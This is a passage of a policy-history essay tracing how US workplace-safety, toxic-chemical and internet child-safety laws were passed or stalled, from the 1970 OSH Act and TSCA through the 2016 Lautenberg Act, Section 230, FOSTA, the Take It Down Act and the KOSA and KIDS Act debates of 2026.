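President Johnson proposed a federal workplace safety law in January 1968, when the government estimated that about 14,000 Americans a year died on the job. The US Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. Unions supported the bill, but few of their leaders treated it as a priority that year. Neither the House nor the Senate voted on it.

In November 1968 an explosion killed 78 coal miners at Farmington, West Virginia, and miners in the state went on strike that winter over black lung disease. Congress passed a strict coal mine safety law in 1969. Meanwhile President Nixon, who hoped to win over blue-collar Democrats, sent Congress a workplace safety bill of his own.

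Once both parties had a bill, the argument moved to who would write the rules. Unions wanted the Labor Department to write them. Business groups preferred Nixon's plan for an independent board, which unions expected business to dominate. Union leaders around 1900 had rejected factory laws for much the same reason.

The Senate passed labor's version 83 to 3 in November 1970, after Senator Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, worked out a compromise. Under it, the Labor Department would set standards and inspect workplaces, and a separate commission would hear employers' appeals. The House voted for a board, but the final text mostly followed the Senate's, and Nixon signed it on December 29.

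Labor made other concessions. Inspectors could not close a dangerous plant without a court order. For two years, the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could also adopt existing voluntary codes without hearings, and its rules about split toilet seats came from those codes.

Unions had supported the 1968 bill too, so their support alone does not explain the result. A Republican president who wanted their members' votes made a large difference, and the mine disaster probably did as well. It also helped that the bills went through the House and Senate labor committees, where unions had their most reliable allies. Later chemical bills went to the commerce and environment committees, where unions had less influence.

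### Vinyl chloride

The law's first major success concerned vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In January 1974 the tire and chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. The legal limit for the gas in workplace air was 500 parts per million, taken from a voluntary code. Italian experiments had already produced the same cancer in rats at 250 parts per million. American companies had known this for about a year but had agreed to keep the results confidential.

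OSHA cut the workplace limit for vinyl chloride to 50 parts per million in April 1974 and then proposed to allow no detectable amount. Consultants for the plastics industry warned that the proposal could eliminate about two million jobs. The final rule, in October, set a limit of 1 part per million, averaged over the working day. The manufacturers sued and lost, then met the limit fairly quickly, partly because Goodrich found a way to strip leftover gas out of the plastic and licensed the method to competitors. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later put the cost of compliance at less than $300 million, about a quarter of what OSHA had expected.

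Few hazards give regulators as clear a case as vinyl chloride did. The cancer it caused was so rare that a handful of deaths at one factory pointed to the chemical, and only a few dozen plants made the gas or the plastic produced from it. Benzene, which causes a more common cancer, was harder to regulate. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's limit of 1 part per million because the agency had not shown that the existing limit left a significant risk.

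Unions also learned from vinyl chloride that under the 1970 law OSHA could act only after a chemical had reached the workplace, and often only after it had killed people. Anthony Mazzocchi of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers, one of the unions most active on health, told a House subcommittee that this was a "body in the morgue" system. He wanted the government to examine chemicals earlier.

### Five years of deadlock over new chemicals

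A bill to do that already existed. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had concluded in a 1971 report that existing laws caught dangerous chemicals too late. A 1977 law journal history, *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, traces the bill from that report to its signing. Nixon proposed letting the EPA restrict hazardous chemicals and set standards for testing them, but did not ask for new chemicals to be reviewed before sale. Congress added that review, and the House and Senate then disagreed about it for most of five years.

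The Senate bill of 1972 required manufacturers to send the EPA test results for almost every new chemical at least 90 days before starting commercial production. If the results were worrying or missing, the agency could restrict the chemical at the end of the 90 days while hearings went on. An earlier, stricter proposal, rejected in committee, would have required the EPA to certify each new chemical.

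The House bill covered only chemicals that the EPA had listed in advance as likely to be dangerous, so the agency would have had to guess which chemicals manufacturers were about to invent. John Quarles, the agency's deputy head, later called this kind of provision "self-defeating".

The House passed its bill in the last week of the 1972 session, which left no time to reconcile it with the Senate's. In July 1973 both chambers again passed similar bills, within a week of each other. A conference committee then met for more than a year but could not agree, with the House members under heavy pressure from the industry.

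The supporters had majorities in both chambers and still lost, much as the drug bill's supporters had in 1936. Environmental groups wanted the Senate's broader review. Unions were on the same side, but they did little more than send a few witnesses and, according to *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, made no concerted effort until 1975.

### What broke the deadlock

By then vinyl chloride had given a clear example of the danger, and other cases followed. In 1975 Virginia closed a plant in Hopewell after the pesticide Kepone had poisoned dozens of its workers, and pollution from the plant led the state to close much of the James River to fishing. New York found PCBs, oily chemicals used in electrical equipment, in fish from the Hudson. CBS broadcast a documentary called *The American Way of Cancer* and arranged a special showing for members of Congress. Supporters of the bill put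 newspaper stories about poisonings into the *Congressional Record* week after week.

The chemical industry was divided. Dow Chemical opposed any law. The president of Rohm and Haas, another manufacturer, supported the strict Senate bill while his company was in court over the deaths of more than twenty workers, allegedly from lung cancer caused by the chemical BCME. The main trade groups accepted that a law was coming and asked for it to be selective.

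Cost became the main argument. Dow estimated that the Senate bill would cost the industry $2 billion a year. The Manufacturing Chemists Association estimated $358 million to $1.3 billion, and the EPA estimated $79 million to $142 million. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed all three estimates, called Dow's the least reliable, and said it would "feel least uncomfortable" with $100 million to $200 million.

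Representative Bob Eckhardt of Texas worked out the compromise on scope. His bill of October 1975 covered every new chemical, as the Senate wanted, but left out mixtures so that companies would not have to notify the EPA each time they changed a blend. The Senate adopted most of his text and passed the bill 60 to 13 on March 26, 1976.

The compromise nearly failed because the Ford administration changed its position. Its environmental officials had supported requiring notice for all new chemicals. In November 1975, a week after industry representatives met senior White House budget staff, the budget director told Congress that the administration now favored a narrower bill. The following May, House members rewrote Eckhardt's bill to satisfy the industry's allies, requiring the EPA to persuade a court before it could keep a new chemical off the market.

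Dow's president had asked employees, customers and suppliers to write to Congress, hoping to kill the bills or at least find enough votes to sustain a veto. But in August the House passed the weaker bill 319 to 45, more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The bill included an amendment from Representative Henson Moore of Louisiana that would have let either chamber cancel EPA rules. President Ford had vetoed a pesticide bill over such a clause ten days before the House vote, and Moore voted against the chemical bill, so the amendment may have been meant to provoke another veto.

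The conference committee dropped Moore's amendment, and both chambers passed the final text on September 28, the Senate by 73 to 6 and the House by 360 to 35. Ford could still have blocked the bill by leaving it unsigned after Congress adjourned and could no longer override him. He signed it on October 11, three weeks before the election.

The history lists several causes for the passage of the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, including the scandals, the unions' new activity, and manufacturers' fear that a Democratic president would sign something stricter. We cannot rank them from the record. But majorities for a bill had existed since 1972. In 1976 the holdouts in conference became willing to settle, and the election gave them, the industry and Ford a reason to do so at the same time.

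### Why the 1976 law was weak

The supporters' largest concession was on testing. Companies had to give 90 days' notice of a new chemical and hand over whatever safety data they had, but they did not have to test it. If the EPA wanted to block a new chemical for lack of data and the company objected, the agency had to go to court. To restrict a chemical already in use, the EPA had to show an "unreasonable risk", a phrase the law did not define, and choose the least burdensome remedy.

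Gus Speth of the Natural Resources Defense Council had correctly warned Congress that without firm duties and deadlines, "you will get some regulation of toxic substances but not much". The law let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without review. Over the next forty years the EPA required testing of only about 200 of them and restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals, including PCBs, which Congress had ordered it to phase out. The agency estimated that about 85 percent of the notices for new chemicals included no health data.

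Asbestos was the worst failure. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses and issued it in 1989. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. After that, the EPA made little use of its power over existing chemicals. Maria Doa, who once led chemical safety reviews at the agency, calls the pre-2016 law "largely ineffective" in an article republished by the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

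These rules favored old chemicals because only new ones needed notice. Most established producers had fought the bill and asked for weaker terms, and they gained this advantage through the resulting concessions. Yandle would instead expect them to have lobbied for it.

### Why chemical makers changed sides

In 2005, Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey introduced the Kids-Safe Chemicals Act, which would have required companies to show that their chemicals were safe. Health and environmental groups supported it, the industry opposed it, and it did not pass. Congress was willing to regulate chemical makers on other grounds, and in 2006 it authorized rules to protect their plants from terrorists. In *Why passage of the Lautenberg Act is a really big deal* (2016), Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) who worked on the issue for two decades, describes the 2005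 bill as mainly a message. The bill's sponsors introduced a longer version almost every year from 2008, and only Democrats supported these bills.

The failure in 2009 and 2010 is the most informative because it shows that a sympathetic majority was not enough to pass Lautenberg's bill while the whole industry opposed it. Democrats held the White House and large majorities in both chambers, but the bill did not reach the floor.

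The industry's public position began to shift in the same period. In 2009 the American Chemistry Council, its main trade group, called for the law's "modernization". The federal law had barely troubled its members, so the pressure came from elsewhere:

- States had begun to write their own rules. California, Maine and Washington passed broad laws in 2008, and several states banned bisphenol A (BPA), a plastics ingredient, from baby bottles. Advocates counted about 70 state chemical safety laws between 2003 and 2010.
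- Customers were dropping products. Walmart and Toys "R" Us stopped selling baby bottles made with BPA after press reports about its effects on hormones, although the FDA still considered it safe.
- Few people trusted the EPA's approval. A manufacturer could not answer a worried retailer by pointing to a government review, because for most chemicals there had never been one.

The European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation added to this, since larger firms already had to prepare safety data for it. A credible federal review would reassure customers, and one national rule would be cheaper to follow than a dozen state ones. Denison credits the state and market campaigns with getting the industry to negotiate. His is the account of a participant who supported the final deal, but the timing is consistent with it.

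### The 2013 bargain and its opponents

In May 2013 Lautenberg surprised his allies by introducing a bill with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican close to the chemical industry. It was the first bill to strengthen the 1976 law that both Republicans and the industry supported. It would have required the EPA to review existing chemicals, and it would have pre-empted many state rules. Lautenberg died less than two weeks after introducing it.

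The bill split the environmental movement. EDF thought it was flawed but worth improving, because no other bill could pass. The Environmental Working Group and many members of Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families, a coalition of several hundred health and environmental groups, thought it would take away the only protection that had worked. Senator Barbara Boxer of California, who chaired the environment committee, agreed with them.

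State attorneys general, nearly all Democrats, became the most effective critics of the pre-emption clause. Under the 2013 text, a state could lose the power to pass new restrictions on a chemical as soon as the EPA classified it, years before the agency acted on it. The attorneys general of California, Massachusetts, New York and other states argued that this would leave a gap in which no government could act. They also worried about the clause's effect on older state laws, especially California's Proposition 65, a 1986 measure that requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects.

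The bill's authorship also became an issue. In March 2015 a Hearst newspaper reporter found that the electronic file of a draft listed the American Chemistry Council as its origin. The council denied having written the bill, and many groups had handled drafts by then, but the discovery suggests that the industry was closely involved.

After Lautenberg's death, Senator Tom Udall of New Mexico took over the negotiations for the Democrats. He and Vitter won over senators one at a time, each in return for a change to the text. Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Cory Booker of New Jersey got limits on pre-emption in April 2015, and the committee then approved the bill 15 to 5. It had 60 co-sponsors by the time the Senate passed it that December. The House had passed a much narrower bill 398 to 1.

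The final version passed the House 403 to 12 in May 2016 and the Senate by voice vote in June. President Obama signed it on June 22 as the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. Labor was one of several supporters this time and far from the leading one, but the law names workers among the vulnerable groups whose risks the EPA must consider.

### What the states lost and kept

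The new law requires the EPA to review existing chemicals against deadlines that citizens can enforce in court. The agency must judge the risk without considering cost and then restrict any chemical that poses an unreasonable risk. It must also make a finding about each new chemical before anyone can sell it. In exchange, states gave up some of their power to regulate a chemical, depending on how far along the EPA is with it.

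| Situation | What a state may do |
|---|---|
| The EPA has not taken up the chemical, or has ranked it a low priority | Restrict it freely |
| The EPA has published the scope of its review of a high-priority chemical | Enforce existing restrictions, but add no new ones until the review ends or misses its deadline, a pause of about three years |
| The EPA has found no unreasonable risk, or has issued a final rule | Adopt and enforce an identical rule, but no different restriction on the uses and risks the EPA considered |
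| The state acted before April 22, 2016, or acts under a law in force on August 31, 2003 | Keep enforcing, whatever the EPA decides |
| The state wants disclosure, monitoring or reporting, or is regulating air, water or waste | Go ahead in most cases, unless the rule conflicts with federal law |

The 2003 date protects Proposition 65, including later additions to its list of chemicals. States can also ask for waivers. During the pause, the EPA must grant a waiver if the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science, and the state gets one automatically if the EPA takes more than 110 days to answer. The pause did not apply to the first ten chemicals the EPA reviewed.

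In one respect the states gave up less than it seems, because the 1976 law already pre-empted most state rules on a chemical once the EPA had regulated it. That clause rarely mattered while the EPA regulated so little. Pre-emption would benefit the industry much more if the EPA became active, which the environmental groups also wanted. The exchange could work because each side's gain depended on the EPA doing its job.

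Critics answered that the two sides faced different risks, because if the EPA was slow, underfunded or hostile, the public would lose the promised rules and a state waiting out the pause would still have lost up to three years. The final text dealt with much of this by permanently pre-empting state rules on a chemical only after the federal decision on that chemical was complete. The car safety law of 1966 did something similar, unlike the self-driving car bills of 2017. The fight over state AI laws is also partly about whether state rules give way before or after a federal rule exists.

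We cannot be sure that pre-emption was decisive, because Republicans also gained control of the Senate in 2015 and other parts of the bill changed along with the clause. But the evidence is about as clear as one law's history can provide. For eight years, bills without an acceptable pre-emption clause attracted no Republican or industry support, and the first bill with one attracted both.

### How the law has fared

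The EPA completed its first review on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers that has killed dozens of workers. In 2020, during President Trump's first term, the agency found that 47 of the solvent's 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk. In 2024, under President Biden, it banned most of them. That year it also restricted asbestos, trichloroethylene and several other chemicals, more than it had in the previous three decades.

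On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the methylene chloride rule and the finding of risk behind it, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*. The same court had rejected the asbestos ban in 1991. The decision sends the chemical back to the EPA ten years after Congress demanded action. States are probably free to act again, because the federal rule that would have pre-empted them no longer exists. In May, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit ordered the EPA to tighten its limits on a flame retardant or justify leaving gaps, according to Borst (2026) in *Court orders EPA to redo Biden-era flame retardant rule*.

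The EPA has also changed its approach with each administration. *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick, 2026) describes the third version since 2016 of the rule that governs reviews. This version would let the agency leave particular uses of a chemical out of its evaluation. In July 2026 the EPA postponed deadlines for protecting workers from two more chemicals. *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals* (Borst) describes the delay as time for industry to install monitors and safety devices.

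The industry's main complaint is now the delay in reviewing new chemicals. The American Chemistry Council's *The Foundation Is Set* (2026) counts more than 444 awaiting review, about 92 percent of them past the legal limit of 90 days and more than 300 pending for over a year. The Council is an interested party, but Paul Tonko, the lead Democrat on the House environment subcommittee, has also called the backlog a problem. Democrats on the Senate committee argued at a hearing in March that the EPA has too few staff to carry out any overhaul Congress may pass, according to Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Deride 'Burdensome' EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews* (2026).

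The industry that helped pass the 2016 law therefore wants to amend it, and the groups that were divided over the law now mostly defend it. This fits well with Gustavsson's distinction between creating a statute and revising one. In January 2026 House Republicans released a draft that would speed up approval of new chemicals and narrow the health concerns the EPA could raise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law*. Democrats on the subcommittee overwhelmingly opposed it, though Borst's *Hearing shows partisan divide over TSCA reforms* reports that the two parties' staff had met half a dozen times about the text.

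A narrower Senate draft in February dealt mainly with new chemicals and would have extended companies' review fees for 20 years. In August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged senators not to weaken the law (SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*).

Congress faced a deadline because the EPA's authority to collect the fees was due to expire on September 30. As the midterm elections approached, Congress postponed the wider changes and extended the fee authority only to December 11, as Bergeson (2026) explains in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. Democrats then won both chambers. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks the outgoing Congress may still renew the fees because they raise money, but will probably leave the rest of the law alone.

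## American internet laws since 1996

Congress has never required an internet company to test a service before launching it. Most American internet laws govern content, personal data or the care that platforms must take of their users, so they are a less direct guide to technical safety regulation than the laws on drugs, cars and chemicals. But some of the companies they bind, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, now train frontier AI models. These laws also had different supporters. Child-protection groups led most of the campaigns, and unions were nearly absent. (The forced sale of TikTok and the rules on reporting cyberattacks belong with the national security laws.)

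### An industry protection inside a decency law

In 1995 Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, proposed making it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. He showed colleagues a blue binder of pornography printed from the internet. Religious conservatives backed him, and the Senate adopted his proposal 84 to 16.

Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, worried that online services took on more legal risk by trying to remove offensive material than by ignoring it. A New York court had just ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it screened its message boards. Its rival CompuServe, which did no screening, had won a similar case in 1991. Cox and Wyden wrote an amendment protecting online services from lawsuits over most of what their users posted and over material the services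 removed in good faith. The industry welcomed it, and the House adopted it 420 to 4.

Cox and Wyden had offered their amendment as an alternative to Exon's, but negotiators from the two chambers put both into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The act passed 414 to 16 in the House and 91 to 5 in the Senate. These votes are weak evidence of support for either provision, because the act was mainly about telephone and cable companies. Civil-liberties groups sued as soon as President Clinton signed it, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules. The Cox-Wyden amendment survived as Section 230.

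The moral campaigners thus lost their part of the law, while the industry kept its own. The online services had opposed Exon, and the two groups shared a statute only because the negotiators combined their proposals, so this was not one of Yandle's alliances, though it resembles one. Courts soon read Section 230 broadly, holding that it protected a service even if the service had ignored a complaint about a harmful post. Since then, most campaigns to make platforms responsible for harm have had to change Section 230 or find a way around it.

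### Privacy for children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) began with the FTC and a small advocacy group, the Center for Media Education. In 1996 the center complained to the FTC about a website that collected personal details from children. Two years later the FTC told Congress that about nine in ten children's sites collected such information and that almost none asked a parent first. Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada introduced a bill that summer, and by October Congress had passed it as part of a large spending law, without a separate recorded vote.

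The law requires sites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Bryan's first version also covered older teenagers. Online businesses objected, and civil-liberties groups worried that a 15-year-old might need permission to read about birth control or abuse, so the sponsors removed teenagers from the bill. Companies also won a clause that treats them as complying if they follow an industry program approved by the FTC.

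The same spending law contained a second measure, the Child Online Protection Act, which made it a crime for commercial websites to show minors sexual material judged harmful to them. Courts blocked it, and it never took effect. COPPA is still in force, and in August 2026 TikTok and its Chinese parent agreed to pay $400 million to settle a COPPA case (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sponsors presented both 1998 measures as ways to protect children, but COPPA restricted data collection while the Child Online Protection Act restricted speech, a difference that has mattered in court ever since.

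### SOPA and PIPA

Section 230 does not cover copyright. Film and music companies got a separate bargain in 1998, under which a platform avoids liability if it removes copied material when the owner complains. The 1998 law did not reach foreign sites. In 2011 Senator Patrick Leahy introduced the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) and Representative Lamar Smith introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA). The bills would have let courts order American search engines, payment companies and internet providers to cut off foreign sites that carried pirated work.

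SOPA and PIPA had unusually diverse supporters, including film studios, record labels, drug makers, the US Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO, whose members include film crews. A Senate committee approved PIPA without opposition. When a House committee held a hearing on SOPA in November 2011, Google sent the only witness who opposed it.

Platforms, engineers and users then campaigned together. Network engineers warned that blocking sites through the internet's address system would interfere with new security measures for that system. On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia closed its English-language site for a day, and Google covered its logo and collected about seven million signatures. A count of members' positions by the news organization ProPublica went from 80 in favor and 31 against to 65 in favor and 101 against by the next day. On January 20 the Senate's leaders postponed the vote on PIPA,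 and neither bill came back.

This is the only case in this section where labor was a prominent supporter, and it lost. The unions were defending jobs threatened by piracy, an interest the platforms did not share. Online harms mostly fall on users, so unions usually have little reason to work on them. An exception is SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which campaigns for a bill against unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and faces because its members earn their living from theirs.

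The protest also bears on Callander's argument that an industry gains political power as voters come to rely on it. Google could reach millions of voters through its home page at almost no cost, but the protest worked partly because those voters had their own reasons to be angry. Platforms have not managed anything comparable against child-safety bills, where many of the voters they would need are worried parents.

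### The anti-trafficking law of 2018

In 2013, 47 state attorneys general asked Congress to exempt state criminal law from Section 230, mainly because of Backpage, a classified-ads site where traffickers advertised women and girls. The industry opposed the change and Congress did not act. In 2016 a federal appeals court threw out a suit by three young women who said they had been trafficked through Backpage as minors. The judges said that Section 230 protected the site and that any remedy had to come from Congress.

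A Senate investigation led by Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Claire McCaskill, a Missouri Democrat, reported in January 2017 that Backpage had edited ads to remove words that suggested the victim was a child. Portman introduced a bill that August. At a hearing in September, Yvonne Ambrose described the murder of her 16-year-old daughter, whom a trafficker had sold through the site. The Internet Association, which represented Google, Facebook and other large platforms, opposed the bill. Oracle, a software company that had fought Google in court for years, supported it.

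In early November the Internet Association switched from opposing the bill to supporting it, after senators narrowed it so that a platform would be liable only if it *knowingly* assisted, supported or facilitated trafficking. Facebook was the first large platform to support it publicly, days after Congress questioned the company about Russian political ads. Smaller technology firms still objected that they could not afford the lawyers and moderators that Facebook could. The House passed the final version, known as FOSTA, 388 to 25 in February 2018. The Senate passed it 97 to 2 in March, with Wyden voting no.

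The evidence that industry division mattered is stronger here than in most of the cases above, because a united industry had stopped a similar request five years earlier. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the Senate investigation, which had given Congress a culprit that no other company wanted to defend.

FOSTA did little of what its supporters had promised. Federal authorities seized Backpage and charged its owners under older statutes days before the president signed the law. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once in about three years and that no victim had yet won damages under the new civil provision. It also found that the market had moved to sites based abroad, whose operators were less willing to help the police.

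Civil-liberties groups had predicted that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid lawsuits. Craigslist closed its personal ads two days after the Senate vote, and other sites banned whole categories of discussion. Sex workers lost places to advertise and to warn one another about violent clients. In a survey by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, about 72 percent of 98 online respondents said the law had made their income less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and self-selected, so it cannot be used to estimate how common these harms were. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the law by interpreting it to cover only deliberate help with prostitution or trafficking.

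### The Take It Down Act

In 2023 a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. According to Senator Ted Cruz, Snapchat took about nine months to remove them and did so only after he intervened. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, through a process similar to the one for pirated films.

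The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in December 2024 by unanimous consent, which needs no vote if no senator objects. House leaders attached it to a year-end spending deal that collapsed. The Senate passed it again in February 2025. This time Melania Trump campaigned for it, the president asked Congress for it in a televised speech, and the House approved it 409 to 2. The president signed it on May 19, 2025.

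The bill had essentially the same wording and supporters both times, and those supporters included Meta, Google and Microsoft. The first lady's campaign probably helped it get floor time in the House, although it might have become law months earlier if the spending deal had held.

Almost no one in Congress raised the objections to the law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that platforms would take down lawful images because they could not check a complaint in 48 hours and faced no penalty for removing too much. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative had campaigned for years for the criminal provision, but opposed the removal rule because an FTC loyal to the president might enforce it selectively. Platforms had until May 2026 to comply, so it is too early to judge whether these objections were right.

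### Bereaved parents and the Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is broader. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced it in 2022, a few months after a former Facebook employee disclosed the company's research on Instagram and teenage girls. Its main provision, a "duty of care", would require platforms to use reasonable care when designing features to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, suicidal behavior, depression and compulsive use.

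The bill's most effective advocates have been parents whose children died after being bullied, blackmailed or sold drugs online. Some had started small foundations in their child's name, and in 2024 about twenty families formed a joint campaign, ParentsSOS, with help from established groups such as Fairplay. They visit congressional offices and attend hearings holding photographs of their children. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg turned around and apologized to them.

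Olson's theory does not explain why these parents campaign, since they can no longer gain from the rule they want. They are closer to the religious and philanthropic groups he set aside. Their tactics explain how the issue stays on the agenda without the kind of focusing event Birkland describes. Like deaths in car crashes, these deaths occur one family at a time and seldom make national news, so the families take their cases to Washington.

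The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024. Gay and transgender rights groups had feared that a conservative state attorney general would call material about gay and transgender people harmful to children, so the sponsors had left enforcement of the bill's duty of care to the FTC. Several of the groups then dropped their opposition. The American Civil Liberties Union still opposed the bill and took about 300 high-school students to Washington to lobby against it.

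House Republican leaders worried that a later Democratic administration could use the same duty against conservative speech. A committee approved a weaker text in September, but it never reached the floor. Microsoft, Snap and X had endorsed versions of KOSA, while Meta and the trade group NetChoice fought it. The industry had also been divided over FOSTA, but this time the bill failed.

The sponsors reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2025 with more than 75 co-sponsors. Both Senate leaders endorsed the bill, and Daily Citizen's *Child Safety Advocates Push Congress to Pass the Kids Online Safety Act* reports a letter of support from more than 400 organizations. The bill then went more than a year without a committee vote.

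### What the House passed instead

In March 2026 a House committee approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on a party-line vote. It combined twelve bills, including a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Instead, platforms would need "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms, such as sexual exploitation and drug sales.

After state officials and safety advocates criticized the bill, the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, negotiated a compromise with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone. Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* suggests that Guthrie may have wanted Democratic votes in case lobbying turned some Republicans against the bill. Pallone got privacy protections for teenagers and a change to pre-emption that let states keep or pass stricter laws, but the bill still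 had no duty of care.

On June 29 the House passed the bill 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The House used a fast procedure that requires two thirds of those voting, so the bill got 11 more votes than it needed. The margin was much narrower than the 409 to 2 vote of the year before.

The compromise divided child-safety advocates. Fifteen children's and medical groups supported the House bill, but Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in their *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the bill could let social media companies escape lawsuits like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. Pallone answered that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling".

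Neither version pleased the industry, but Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) quotes an industry source who preferred the House's "reasonable" standard because companies already know how to work under it. Free-speech groups opposed both versions. The EFF argued that although the bills state that they do not require age verification, a company that is liable when it *should have known* a user was a minor will want to see a driver's license or scan a face, and adults will have to go through the same check.

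On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA, including the duty of care, by voice vote. Parents in the room held placards of the children they had lost (Liu, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, 2026). Some Democrats had reservations. Senator Edward Markey repeated the older fear that officials could use the law against gay and transgender teenagers, and said the FTC's treatment of transgender children had increased that danger (*Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026).

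*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House then offered to support KOSA, federal age checks and the bill on digital copies of voices and faces if Congress would block some state laws on AI. In the chemical bargain of 2016, the industry accepted stricter federal rules on the same products for which it wanted relief from the states. Here parents would get a law about social media, while people protected by the blocked state AI laws would lose that protection. Some child-safety groups also work on AI, so they could both gain and lose from such a trade.

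### How well the pattern holds

One reading of this history is that child-protection campaigns win almost unanimous votes for narrow rules, while proposals for broad duties on platforms stall because of industry resistance and disputes over free speech and pre-emption. The recent bills only partly support this reading.

| Measure | What it does | Senate | House | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
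| FOSTA | Makes platforms liable for knowingly helping sex trafficking | 97–2 | 388–25 | Law since 2018 |
| Take It Down Act | Requires removal of intimate images on request | Unanimous consent, twice | 409–2 | Law since 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Lets victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes | Unanimous consent, twice | No vote | Waiting in the House |
| COPPA 2.0 | Extends children's privacy rules to teenagers under 17 | Unanimous consent | Passed a version inside the KIDS Act | Chambers differ |
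| KOSA | Puts a duty of care on platform design | 91–3 in 2024 | No vote on the Senate text | Approved in committee |
| KIDS Act | Requires reasonable policies, parental tools and audits | No vote | 267–117 | Waiting in the Senate |

A narrow bill is not guaranteed to pass. The DEFIANCE Act is about as narrow as the Take It Down Act and no large industry opposes it, yet Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as having passed only the Senate. KOSA lost few Senate votes over its breadth, and failed because House leaders did not schedule it. Members may risk little by joining a lopsided vote in one chamber, particularly if they expect the other chamber to stop the bill.

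FOSTA and the Take It Down Act both regulate content, and both passed with nearly unanimous support because each dealt with material that hardly any member would defend. KOSA lost support in the House because each party could imagine the other deciding what counts as harmful. These cases suggest that Michael Frank of CSIS was too broad in predicting in 2023 that any AI bill touching on content would lose bipartisan support.

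Large platforms also backed the two laws, so these cases cannot show how much a narrow rule mattered apart from industry support. A narrow rule makes that support easier to get. Meta can remove an image on request with staff it already has, but a duty to prevent depression could expose it to years of lawsuits over its main product.

### States and courts

States have passed broader laws than Congress, often by large margins, and then had to defend them in court. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which drew on British rules for children's data, passed unanimously in 2022. It would have required companies to assess, before launching a feature, whether the feature could expose children to harmful material. This was the closest any of these laws came to requiring a safety assessment before release. NetChoice sued, and in August 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the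 requirement because it forced companies to give opinions about lawful speech.

Other state laws had mixed results in court. By the end of 2025, courts had struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required a parent's consent for social media accounts, but the Supreme Court had let Mississippi enforce a similar law while a lawsuit against it continued. Most of California's 2024 law restricting "addictive" feeds for minors survived its first appeal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), courts look hardest at rules that single out particular content or keep minors off a platform. They have been more willing to accept limits on design features, and have found that some of these do not restrict speech.

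The House bill would require platforms to hire an independent auditor within 18 months of enactment and every year afterwards, and to send the results to the FTC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). An audit of whether a company's safeguards exist and work may be easier to defend than a demand that the company say which lawful speech is dangerous.

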